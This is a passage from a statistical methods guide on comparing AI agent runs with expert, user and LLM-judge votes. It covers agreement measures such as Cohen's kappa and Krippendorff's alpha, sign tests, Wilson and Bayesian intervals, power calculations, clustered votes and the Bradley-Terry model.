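| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.2% | 0.643 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings have the same order, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated. The correlations are low partly because many of the agents are close in rating. On the full set of votes, six of the 12 have such similar ratings that the highest of the six would beat the lowest only about three times in five, so a few changed votes can reorder them.

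The 67% is hard to assess because each pair received only one human vote, so there is no figure for agreement between people. ToolEval lacks this figure too. WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time, counting it as half an agreement when one called a tie and the other had a preference. If users of data analyses agree at a similar rate, the LLM judges are not far below the agreement expected from another person.

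Even so, the disagreements between users and judges follow a pattern. Users chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, compared with an average of 56.7% for the judges. The judges chose the analysis with more tool calls 67.9% of the time, compared with 60.6% for users. In their written explanations, the judges stressed validation, consistent numbers and statistical support.

Users and judges differed most on 37 pairs in which the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these pairs (40.5%), while the three judges chose it in 68% to 78%.

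The evidence is too weak to conclude that users prefer attractive charts to correct results. With 37 pairs, the 95% interval for the users' figure runs from roughly 26% to 57%, so they may have had no preference either way. LLM judges also rated which report was more correct, and no statistician checked those ratings. The finding that the judges favored the more correct report more often than users did is therefore somewhat circular, because the judges' own ratings determined which report counted as more correct.

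One disagreement does suggest what an expert could contribute. In a study of survival times, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, while all three judges chose the other. Two of the judges credited that report with handling incomplete follow-up properly and with not treating a non-significant result as proof that two groups were the same. Treating it as proof is a well-known error that someone without statistical training could easily miss.

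These voters were users working on their own problems, not recruited experts. They knew best what they needed but may not have been able to tell whether an analysis was sound. An expert judging someone else's task is better able to check the analysis but may not know what that person needs. Where possible, the person who set the task should vote on usefulness, read the expert's list of errors, and vote again. A changed vote would show that the errors mattered to that person.

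### Does a useful-looking run turn out to be useful?

When raters vote on usefulness, they predict which answer will help more. Few studies check these predictions, and the two described here give some reason for caution.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, had 162 people each work with one of six language models on three tasks, such as drafting a message to a recruiter. Before starting, each person saw a web page that described the model either accurately, as better than it was, or as worse than it was. For example, someone using GPT-3.5 might read that it was GPT-5.

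People who had read the flattering description started with higher opinions of the model, and the gap narrowed with use but did not close. The quality of their work depended on the actual model, not the description. Changes in their ratings were linked to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt using it, but not significantly to how well they had done.

This is a good argument for hiding the systems' names, but a weaker one against comparing runs side by side, because each participant used only one model. Morabito and colleagues extend their conclusion to the votes behind public leaderboards, but platforms like DSArena hide the names until people have voted, which removes the most obvious source of such expectations.

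Manglik and colleagues ran a more direct test, although it compared diagnostic reports about agents rather than trajectories. One report came from their own system and the other from a version of Anthropic's Claude Code that shares work among several agents. Both covered the same 250 trajectories from an agent that edits spreadsheets.

Twelve professional software engineers with experience building agents scored all 23 findings from the two reports without knowing which system had produced each one. They rated each finding from 1 to 5 on correctness, depth, evidence and actionability. The average scores were almost equal, at 4.25 for the team's system and 4.22 for the rival system.

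In a practical test, twelve engineers each received one of the two reports, again without knowing its source, and had up to 90 minutes to improve the spreadsheet agent. The team then ran the improved agents on 100 new tasks, of which the original agent had passed 27.0%. On average, engineers with the rival report raised the pass rate by 16.2 percentage points, and those with the team's report raised it by 30.4.

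The 14-point gap between the groups is large, but each group had only six people, and the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 25 points. Everyone in a group read the same report, so the result could reflect one report that happened to turn out well as much as a better system. The gains over the original agent are less certain than the gap, because the paper also reports a 44% pass rate for that agent on a different set of 50 tasks. In a second test, on professional tasks with long documents, neither report helped much. The eight engineers given the team's report gained 1.05 points on average, and the eight given the rival report lost 1.04.

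The engineers never gave an overall verdict, so we can't conclude that their ratings failed to predict what would help. They scored one finding at a time, and the average of the four criteria has the same weaknesses as any equally weighted sum. A report can also be worth more than its separate findings if together they point to the right repair. The engineers disagreed so much over individual scores that small differences in the averages mean very little.

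LLM judges compared the reports as wholes, choosing the one an engineer would find more useful for fixing the agent. The team's system had the higher win rate, in line with the practical test. But the judges seem to have rewarded the number of findings, even when some had no basis. When Manglik and colleagues removed findings that a separate check had rated as unsupported, the judges preferred the unfiltered report in 13 of 16 rounds. Voters on Search Arena similarly favoured responses with more citations.

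Neither study tested whether an expert's overall verdict on two trajectories predicts which one would help more in practice. Organisers who need to know can add a small practical test to the review. In the caterer example, they would give each answer to different members of staff and record how long it took them to make a booking within the budget. The same person can't test both answers, because anyone who has used one already knows a caterer to call.

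Such a test need not take longer than rating. In Manglik and colleagues' study, engineers spent about 24 hours in total scoring the 23 findings and at most 18 hours on the practical test with the spreadsheet agent. But the practical test compared only one report from each system, and repeating it for 40 pairs of runs would take hundreds of hours. A practical test makes most sense for a few tasks where the experts disagreed or where a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

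## How far experts agree with one another

Organisers can check how much a result depends on one expert's taste by having a second expert judge the same pairs without seeing the first expert's votes. How often the two agree is easy to count but harder to interpret, especially when one system wins most of the pairs.

### Four ways to measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. Its weakness is that it includes agreement by chance. Two raters who flip coins to choose between A and B will match on about half the pairs.

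Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which depends on how often each rater chose each verdict. If each rater chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, they would both choose A by chance on 36% of pairs (0.6 × 0.6) and both choose B on 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so Pₑ is 52%. Kappa is negative when raters agree less often than expected by chance.

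Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more raters. The formula is the same, but Pₒ is the share of rater pairs that agree, averaged over all comparisons. With three raters, a 3–0 vote counts as full agreement because all three pairs agree, while a 2–1 vote counts as one-third agreement because only one pair does. Pₑ is calculated from all raters' pooled votes.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

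α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha also works with graded answers, so a split between "A slightly better" and "A much better" can count as a smaller disagreement than one between "A much better" and "B much better".

| Design of the review | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two experts judge every pair and answer A, B or tie | Cohen's kappa |
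| Three or more experts, with the same number of votes on every pair | Fleiss' kappa |
| Some pairs have fewer votes than others, or experts grade the strength of their preference | Krippendorff's alpha |

Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, compared Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha in simulations. The two gave almost identical results when the data were complete and the categories unordered. They then deleted half the ratings at random in three of the simulations. Fleiss' kappa, which has to drop every item with a missing rating, was off by more than 20%, while alpha was off by less than 1%.

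Whichever measure the organisers choose, they need to decide how to count ties. Suppose two raters pick the same run on 28 of 40 pairs and opposite runs on four, and on the other eight only one of them calls a tie. They agree on 70% of all pairs, but on 88% if the organisers leave out the eight with a tie. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of how language models diagnose pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring, keeps "not applicable" as a regular label because deciding that the evidence is insufficient is itself a judgement. The same reasoning supports keeping ties as a regular label.

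### Why a lopsided result lowers kappa

Suppose two raters judge 40 pairs in each of two invented reviews. They disagree on eight pairs both times.

| Votes | Close contest | Lopsided contest |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters chose A | 20 | 31 |
| Both raters chose B | 12 | 1 |
| First rater chose A, second chose B | 4 | 4 |
| First rater chose B, second chose A | 4 | 4 |

Raw agreement is 32 out of 40, or 80%, in both. In the close contest, each rater chose A 24 times, or 60% of the time, so chance agreement is 52%:

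κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

In the lopsided contest, each rater chose A 35 times, or 87.5% of the time. Chance agreement is 0.875² + 0.125², or 78%:

κ = (0.80 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) = 0.09

The raters disagreed on eight pairs in each contest. In the close contest, chance would produce about 19 disagreements. In the lopsided contest, two people who each picked five pairs at random for B would disagree on about nine, so the raters did hardly better than chance at picking out the same pairs for B.

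Each rater preferred system A on 35 of the 40 pairs, so either one alone would have picked the same overall winner. But a developer who wants to know which tasks suit system B will learn almost nothing from the ratings, because each rater preferred B on five pairs and only one of those pairs was the same for both.

Kappa also depends on how the organisers code the votes. Suppose system A appeared on the left in half the pairs. If the organisers record each vote as "left" or "right" instead of by system, the lopsided votes divide about evenly, chance agreement falls to roughly 50%, and kappa rises to about 0.6. Kappa by system measures whether raters agree on which pairs are exceptions to the overall preference, while kappa by side measures whether they agree more than people who click without reading. Both measures are reasonable, so a paper should state which coding it used.

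#### Measures that adjust for the imbalance

Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, sets chance agreement at 50% whatever the votes:

PABAK = 2Pₒ − 1

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the share of all votes that went to A.

| Measure | Close contest | Lopsided contest |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.58 | 0.09 |
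| PABAK | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Agreement on A | 83% | 89% |
| Agreement on B | 75% | 20% |

PABAK stays the same, but with two possible verdicts it only rescales raw agreement, so it adds no information. In the lopsided contest AC1 rises while kappa falls, so a team that chose its measure after seeing the votes could report agreement as low as 0.09 or as high as 0.74.

The last two rows are the most informative. They show what share of the votes for a system the other rater matched. In the lopsided contest, the two raters cast ten votes for B in total, but only two of those votes were on the same pair.

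Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, recommend reporting such figures beside kappa. In their example, two examiners looked at the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but nearly all of those agreements were "yes", and kappa was 0.18. When the team rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements split about evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. In the real data, agreement was 94% on "yes" and 22% on "no".

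#### A case from machine translation

In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026), native speakers judged whether translated lines of dialogue met specific requirements, such as using a polite form of address. About 80% of the verdicts were "yes".

| Language | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 70.0% | 0.093 |
| Bengali | 68.6% | 0.125 |
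| Korean | 77.2% | 0.280 |

Haznitrama and Oh attribute the low kappas to the imbalance and argue that the annotators were not working at random. That is probably true, but the imbalance doesn't fully explain the low kappas. The annotators agreed that most translations were acceptable but disagreed about which ones were not. For Indonesian, with 80% "yes" verdicts and 70% agreement, when one annotator said "no", a second would also say "no" only about a quarter of the time, compared with a fifth by chance.

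Kappa can be zero even when raters almost always agree. Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, compared human annotators with an LLM judge on whether reasoning traces met certain standards. On one standard, each annotator passed all 200 traces and the judge passed 199. Raw agreement was 99.5%, but kappa was 0 because nearly every trace passed, which left little room for disagreement.

A review should publish the full table of votes along with raw agreement and a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. Verbal labels such as "substantial" for a kappa above 0.6 can mislead because, as Zapf and colleagues point out, the same cutoff can mean different things when the balance of verdicts differs.

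### Agreement on real agent runs

The figures for AI agents vary enormously with the question. Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTBOUNDARY*, tested whether agents carry out permitted tasks that look risky and refuse forbidden ones that look routine. Annotators on a professional platform, who had training and practice examples, scored the runs without comparing them side by side. For 128 sets of runs, more than one annotator gave scores:

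| Question | Exact agreement | Agreement within one point |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 0 to 3 | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| Risk of the tool calls, 0 to 3 | 91.5% | 91.7% |
| Obvious tool misuse, yes or no | 98.6% | Does not apply |

Part of the gap between experts' agreement on tool use and their agreement on usefulness comes from the rating form, because a four-point scale offers more ways to differ than a yes-or-no box. Rare flags could also inflate the 98.6% agreement on tool use. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem: when most cases are negative, raters can reach high agreement just by agreeing on those.

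How much this matters depends on how often the annotators flagged misuse. If both flagged at the same rate, 98.6% agreement would correspond to these kappas:

| Share of cases flagged | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 |
| 2% | 0.64 |
| 1% | 0.29 |
| 0.7% | About 0 |

If each annotator flagged 0.7% of cases, they would never have flagged the same one. A low rate is plausible because the form asked only about obvious misuse. The 98.6% agreement is therefore weak evidence that raters can agree on subtler faults, such as a currency lookup without a date. The kappa of 0.767 for Fan and colleagues' step labels is better evidence that people can agree on tool use.

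The disagreement on helpfulness is harder to dismiss, because scores differed by two points or more in nearly a third of the comparisons, on a scale from 0 to 3. The form's wording may be partly responsible. A refusal was supposed to count as helpful on forbidden tasks, but annotators were asked how likely the run was to complete "the intended task goal". One annotator could therefore give a refusal 3 for doing the right thing, while another could give it 0 for not doing the task.

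Agreement can be much higher in a blind side-by-side comparison. Saad and colleagues had two annotators compare 100 pairs of reasoning traces from an AI investigator in Avalon, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. The annotators scored each trace on four criteria and then chose the better one. They chose the same trace in 97 pairs (kappa 0.94). These traces all had the same six fields and were far shorter than most agent trajectories, so agreement on trajectories will probably be lower. WebGPT's contractors agreed on 73% of comparisons, and the surgeons who graded search results had a weighted kappa of 0.460.

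### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements come from careless errors. In the bookkeeper's task, a rater may miss the duplicate invoice because it appears near the end of a long log, and will change their vote once someone points it out.

Other disagreements arise because the criteria are unclear, for example about whether the outdated filing fee counts as a tool error. If the instructions didn't cover this, the organisers need to set a rule and have both raters judge the affected pairs again.

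Experts can also disagree because they want different things from an agent. One thinks the events manager most needs a caterer to call today, while another wouldn't recommend any caterer without all three price lists. More facts or clearer instructions won't necessarily make them agree. ToolLLM's experts differed in the same way over how much checking a task needed.

The votes look the same in all these cases, so organisers need a short written reason with each vote. They can also return a disputed pair to both raters, without revealing how the other voted, so each has a chance to catch an oversight. Repeating a few pairs several weeks later shows how often raters reverse their own decisions.

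Raters sometimes lack the information they need. Haznitrama and Oh's annotators spoke the language of the translation but could not see the original line. They marked 8% to 17% of their verdicts "Unsure", depending on the language. In three of the four languages, these verdicts matched the LLM judge's less often than their other verdicts did. Experts rating agent trajectories face a similar problem when they don't know the user's budget or deadline.

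Side-by-side comparison removes one common cause of disagreement, which is that some raters score more severely than others. A severe rater who would give both runs low scores can still pick the same winner as a generous one. When Haznitrama and Oh's annotators rated how meaningful each requirement was from 1 to 5, one Korean annotator averaged 2.40 and the other two averaged 3.68 and 3.23. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, note that the usual agreement measures assume everyone reads the scale the same way.

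### Turning several votes into one verdict

Majority vote is quick and hard to manipulate. It needs an odd number of raters and a rule for when three raters answer A, B and tie. Its main drawback is that a 2–1 vote counts the same as a 3–0 vote in the win rate, even if only the dissenter noticed an error such as a duplicate invoice.

Discussion lets a rater who noticed something the others missed tell them about it. It works well for factual errors, but it takes more expert time, and the most senior or persuasive rater may sway the others on matters of taste.

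Agreement after a discussion also doesn't measure how reliably people judge alone. Raters who initially agreed on 60% of pairs and raters who initially agreed on 95% will both reach 100% if they discuss every disagreement until they settle it. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that uses social media comments to track harms from AI, avoids this problem by reporting agreement from before the discussion. Two annotators judged each sample separately, then resolved their differences to create a reference set.

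When experts disagree over values, it makes sense to report the split. A developer can do more with "two of three experts preferred the quick recommendation, and one wanted all the prices" than with a single win for Run B, but split verdicts are harder to turn into a ranking.

A review can combine independent voting, discussion and majority voting. The organisers lock the independent votes and calculate agreement from them. The experts then discuss only the pairs where their reasons suggest an oversight or a gap in the instructions. The published win rate can be based on the majority vote for each pair, with the number of split votes reported beside it.

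### What extra raters buy

Suppose each pair has a correct verdict, with no ties, and each rater finds it 75% of the time. If three raters make their mistakes independently, the majority is right whenever all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.42 + 0.42 = 0.84

With three raters, the majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. Five raters would raise this to 90% and seven to 93%, so each further pair adds less accuracy than the one before.

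The organisers can get the majority verdict of three raters without collecting three votes on every pair. When the first two raters agree, a third vote can't change the majority, so only the pairs on which they disagree need one. Under these assumptions that is 37.5% of pairs, or 15 out of 40. At the 68 minutes per vote that Zhou and colleagues' experts needed, skipping the other 25 third votes would save about 28 hours. Agreement statistics should then use only the first two votes, because the third votes all come from disputed pairs and would make agreement look lower than it was.

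Taking a majority vote improves accuracy less when raters share biases. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain something that misleads every rater, such as a polished answer based on an outdated page. If each rater is still right 75% of the time overall, they must be right on about 94% of the remaining pairs. A majority of three is then right only 79% of the time, and adding more similar raters cannot raise that above 80%.

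Two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time agree on about 63% of pairs. If they instead share the trap, they agree on about 91%. This higher agreement makes their panel look much more reliable, but its majority verdict is wrong more often.

Calibration sessions may teach all the raters the organiser's blind spots along with the criteria, so raters can agree with one another and still miss the same faults. Recruiting experts with different backgrounds helps, though it will probably lower agreement. A more direct check is to plant a known fault in a few pairs and count how many raters catch it. Haznitrama and Oh tested three LLM judges this way, altering one requirement in a translation at a time, and the judges caught between 81% and 90% of the changes.

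## What a small number of pairs can show

The organisers must decide whether one agent's lead is larger than chance would produce. Suppose experts compare two agents on 24 tasks and find Agent A more useful on 15, Agent B more useful on five, and the two tied on four. Assume for now that each task gets one verdict and that the verdicts are independent.

### Counting wins, losses and ties

As with Zhou and colleagues' votes, the headline figure depends on the treatment of ties:

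| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Result for A |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 15 / 20 | 75% |
| Count each as half a win | (15 + 2) / 24 | 71% |
| Count them as pairs A didn't win | 15 / 24 | 62.5% |
| Subtract losses from wins | (15 − 5) / 24 | 42 points |

All four rules are correct, but they give different results for an even contest. The first two give 50%, the third gives less than 50% whenever there are ties, and the last gives zero. A system can therefore "win 45%" under the third rule and still be well ahead.

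In a large blind comparison, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 physicians compared answers to medical questions, most of which came from the platform of OpenEvidence, a specialised tool. On accuracy, physicians preferred OpenEvidence to GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.5 in 14.7%, and about 40% were ties. OpenEvidence therefore won less than half of all comparisons but about three-quarters of those that were not ties. The study's main measure was wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons, including ties.

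### The exact sign test

The sign test uses only the decided pairs. It starts from the assumption that raters are equally likely to prefer either system, as if each verdict were a coin toss, and asks how often a split at least as uneven as the observed one would occur. For w wins in n decided pairs, where w is more than half of n, the two-sided p-value is:

p = 2 × [C(n, w) + C(n, w + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

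If raters had no preference between A and B, 20 decided pairs would be like 20 coin tosses, which have 1,048,576 possible sequences. A gets 15 or more wins in 21,700 of them, and B does in another 21,700, so p for 15 wins is 43,400 / 1,048,576, or 0.041. With 14 wins, p rises to 0.115. A result is usually called significant when p is below 0.05, so one changed vote can decide how a paper describes its result. With five decided pairs or fewer, the result isn't significant even if A wins every pair.

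A sign test's p-value is not the probability that the two systems are equally good, and it does not reflect how much better the preferred runs were. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026), a comparison of coding agents, uses the sign test for the direction of the difference and reports average scores separately for its size.

Dropping the ties can also make a small practical difference look large. If A won 15 pairs, lost five and tied 80, p would still be 0.041, although most users wouldn't notice a difference. The number of ties should always appear next to the p-value.

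A comparison can be clear overall but uncertain for some subsets of the data. In *Reconstruction* (2026), a test of whether AI systems can recover a paper's idea from its bibliography, a multi-agent system had 343 wins, 160 losses and 140 ties against the best single model on each paper. That lead is far beyond chance, but on machine-learning papers the split was 50 to 35, with p at about 0.13. Even 85 decided comparisons were not enough to establish which did better on those papers.

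### An interval for the win rate

An interval is more informative than a p-value because it gives the range of win rates that fit the votes. For small samples, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With p̂ as the observed win rate and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 15 wins out of 20, the centre is (0.75 + 0.096) / 1.192, or 71%, and the margin is 0.213 / 1.192, or about 18 points. The interval runs from 53% to 89%, so A's lead could be very small or very large.

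The textbook alternative, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), gives 56% to 94% for the same votes. It fails with 20 wins out of 20, because its margin is then zero, as if there were no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested methods for calculating uncertainty intervals on simulated evaluations with known success rates and 3, 10, 30 or 100 data points. With 100 data points, textbook intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, also fell short. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals performed well even on the smaller sets.

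#### A Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is how plausible each win rate was before the review, and updates it with the votes. If every win rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, w wins and l losses give a Beta(1 + w, 1 + l) distribution. For A's 15 wins and five losses, this is Beta(16, 6). Its middle 95% runs from 53% to 89%, the same as Wilson's interval after rounding.

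The advantage is that organisers can estimate how likely A is to be better, which is what people usually want to know. Given this prior, there is a 98.7% probability that A's true win rate is above 50%, and about a 90% probability that it is above 60%. A developer who would switch agents only for a win rate above 60% can use the second figure directly.

A flat prior treats a 95% win rate as no less plausible than 55%, even if B is last month's version of A and a large gap is unlikely. A sceptic could start as though 20 earlier pairs had split evenly. The same votes would then give an average estimate of 62.5% instead of 73%, and the probability that A is better would fall to about 95%. Bowyer and colleagues use flat priors because other choices are hard to justify. A small review can report results under both priors to show how much the choice matters.

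### How many pairs are enough?

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a difference that really exists. It depends on how large the difference is, which nobody knows beforehand, so organisers should calculate it for several possibilities. This table assumes independent decided pairs and the exact sign test:

| Decided pairs | Wins needed for p < 0.05 | Power if the true win rate is 60% | 65% | 80% |
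|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 25% | 80% |
| 40 | 27 | 21% | 44% | 98% |
| 50 | 33 | 24% | 51% | 99% |
| 100 | 61 | 46% | 83% | Nearly 100% |

With 40 pairs, then, a review will probably miss a true win rate of 65%. A common target is 80% power, for which the normal approximation gives the necessary number of decided pairs:

n = [0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

By this approximation, 80% power takes about 85 pairs if the true win rate is 65% and 194 if it is 60%. Zhou and colleagues' experts took 68 minutes per pair, and at that rate one rater would need about 220 hours for 194 pairs. The exact test needs slightly more pairs than the approximation suggests. With 85 pairs, 53 wins are needed for significance and power is about 74%. With 90 pairs, power is 81%.

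Ties increase the number of pairs needed. If raters call 40% of pairs ties, as the physicians did when comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, organisers need about 142 pairs to get 85 without a tie.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) approximates the number of judgements needed for 90% power as n ≈ 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the true win rate from 50%. For a 65% win rate, this gives 117, close to the 114 that *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) calculated for its study of whether LLM judges favour their own answers. Because δ is squared, halving it quadruples the number of judgements needed.

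#### When a small study does find something

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, warned that many human evaluations of language systems were too small, and that significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the size of an effect. If A's true win rate is 65%, a review with 20 decided pairs can reach significance only if A wins at least 75% of them. The average win rate among such significant results would be about 79%. A reader who sees only those results would therefore expect too much of the new agent.

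Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 decided judgements to check whether a full study is feasible. In one example, a 56% win rate from 50 pilot judgements implies that 731 are needed. But the Wilson interval for 28 wins out of 50 is 42% to 69%. If the true rate were 69%, about 74 judgements would be enough, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to find. A pilot of this size is more useful for detecting a very large lead than for deciding the size of the next study.

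#### No significant difference does not mean equal

A small review that finds no significant difference may have had too few pairs to detect one. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), graders accepted 21.4% of the work from an agent built on Gemini and 9.5% from each of two rivals. On the 70 prompts with grades for all three agents, there was no detectable difference between any two of them. These results don't establish that the Gemini agent was twice as good as its rivals or that all three were equally good.

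To claim that two agents are equivalent, organisers have to say in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies inside that range. If the range is 45% to 55%, they will need many hundreds of decided pairs, so a review with 40 can't establish equivalence.

### Why 120 votes are not 120 pieces of evidence

The calculations so far assume that votes are independent. Suppose instead that three raters judge the same 40 pairs and cast 120 votes. If A's run on the filing-fee task uses the right fee and B's doesn't, all three raters will probably vote for A for that reason. The second and third votes confirm the first, but they add little evidence about how A would do on other tasks.

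Statisticians measure this overlap with the within-pair correlation, ρ. It is 0 if one rater's vote is no guide to another's on the same pair, and 1 if they always match. For N pairs with m votes each, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is:

effective votes = Nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

With 40 pairs, three raters and a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 between raters' votes on the same pair, the effective number of independent votes is 120 / 2, or 60. Ten raters would cast 400 votes, equivalent to about 73 independent ones, and no number of raters could bring the total above 80. When votes record which system won, ρ is roughly the same as kappa. Higher agreement makes each verdict more trustworthy, but each extra rater then adds less.

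The difference can change whether a result is statistically significant. If A wins 72 of the 120 votes, a sign test that treats the votes as independent gives p = 0.035. With 60 independent votes, the same 60% win rate (36 wins) gives p = 0.155.

#### One rater's taste

Votes on different pairs are also not independent when the same person casts them. A rater who likes short answers will favour the system that writes them across tasks. With a correlation of even 0.05 between that rater's votes, 40 of them would provide only as much evidence of what experts in general prefer as about 14 independent votes.

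In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an analysis ignores that the same people rated many conversations. They used a dataset in which the same 123 people had rated the safety of all 350 conversations, and simulated a comparison between a good model and a slightly worse one. With 5,000 ratings, p was 0.019 when the analysis treated each conversation's raters as a new group, and 0.045 when it tracked each rater across conversations.

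Pandita and colleagues recommend collecting more ratings per item, but their advice addresses a different problem from the formula above. Opinions about offensive language vary widely, and many of the measures they tested depend on the whole spread of opinion. For an overall win rate, more tasks usually help more. Three experts with 120 votes to spend could all judge the same ten pairs, to measure agreement, and divide another 90 among them. That covers 100 tasks instead of the original plan's 40, but it requires finding and running 60 more tasks.

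#### Resampling by task

The easiest safe analysis is to reduce the votes to one majority verdict per task and run the sign test on those verdicts. Resampling by task keeps more detail, such as the difference between a 3–0 and a 2–1 vote. A program draws 40 tasks at random with replacement, keeping each task's votes together, and calculates the win rate. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the win rates.

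Each resampled bundle should contain all the results that are likely to rise and fall together. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of the same question are not independent. *Same Model, Different Harness* resamples whole software repositories because tasks from the same codebase share its difficulties.

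This is still a bootstrap, so Bowyer and colleagues' warning about small samples applies. If A wins every task, every resample gives A a 100% win rate and the interval has zero width. Organisers can resample raters as well as tasks, but with only three raters the result is crude, because one in nine draws contains the same person three times. Reporting each rater's win rate separately is more honest, because it shows whether an overall 70% comes from rates of 69%, 70% and 71% or from 95%, 65% and 50%.

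### Running the same agent again

An agent can do well on a task in one run and badly in the next with no change to its software. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and collected 60,000 trajectories. An agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst runs. The results still varied when the model's temperature was set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words.

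Results on individual tasks varied far more than the averages. The agent DeepSWE-preview had an average success rate of 34.4%. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. On many tasks, a rater who saw only one attempt could have seen either a success or a failure, depending on which attempt was chosen.

*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with different tasks. Among genuine attempts, differences between repeated runs of the same setup accounted for 53.9% of the variation in scores, more than all the differences between setups.

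A sign test on 40 tasks with one run each allows for chance variation between runs, provided the organisers didn't choose which runs to include. It can't support a claim about a single task, such as "B is better at invoices", because B might lose the next attempt at the same invoice.

Repeated attempts are also less useful than new tasks for estimating the overall win rate. If results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, 60 pairs from three attempts at each of 20 tasks give only as much information as 37.5 pairs from separate tasks. Repeats are most useful after a surprising result. If an agent enters an invoice twice in one run, ten more attempts at the same task will help a developer decide whether the error is rare or common, and those attempts don't need side-by-side rating.

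### Testing three scales at once

Comparing two systems on retrieval, tool use and usefulness gives three chances of a significant result by luck. If the systems were equal and the three scales were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be up to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Ratings on the scales are correlated, so the chance is between 5% and 14%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 3, or 0.0167. A system then needs 16 wins out of 20 decided pairs instead of 15, or 28 out of 40 instead of 27. Holm's method gives the same protection but can detect more. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 3, the next with 0.05 / 2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first failure. Take three scales with 40 decided pairs each:

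| Scale | Wins for A | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 30 | 0.002 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| Usefulness | 27 | 0.038 | 0.025 | No |
| Tool use | 24 | 0.268 | Not reached | No |

Without the correction for testing three scales, the organisers would also have declared A more useful. They can avoid needing the correction by naming usefulness as the main question before anyone votes and using the other two scales only to help explain the result. Choosing the main question after seeing the votes would again raise the chance of a false positive.

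Comparing more systems increases the number of tests too. *mimeo* (2026) judged one system against three baselines on two scales and treated the six comparisons as one family. Organisers who check the p-value after every few pairs and stop as soon as it drops below 0.05 will also find false winners more than 5% of the time.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper by R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry, turns comparisons into a ranking. It gives each system i a strength βᵢ and assumes that the probability of i beating j depends only on the gap between their strengths:

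P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ))

When only two systems are compared, a Bradley-Terry model adds nothing to the win rate. If A wins 15 decided pairs and B wins five, the model's best estimate of the gap is ln(15/5), or 1.10. Converting 1.10 back into a probability gives 75%, which is the share of decided pairs that A won.

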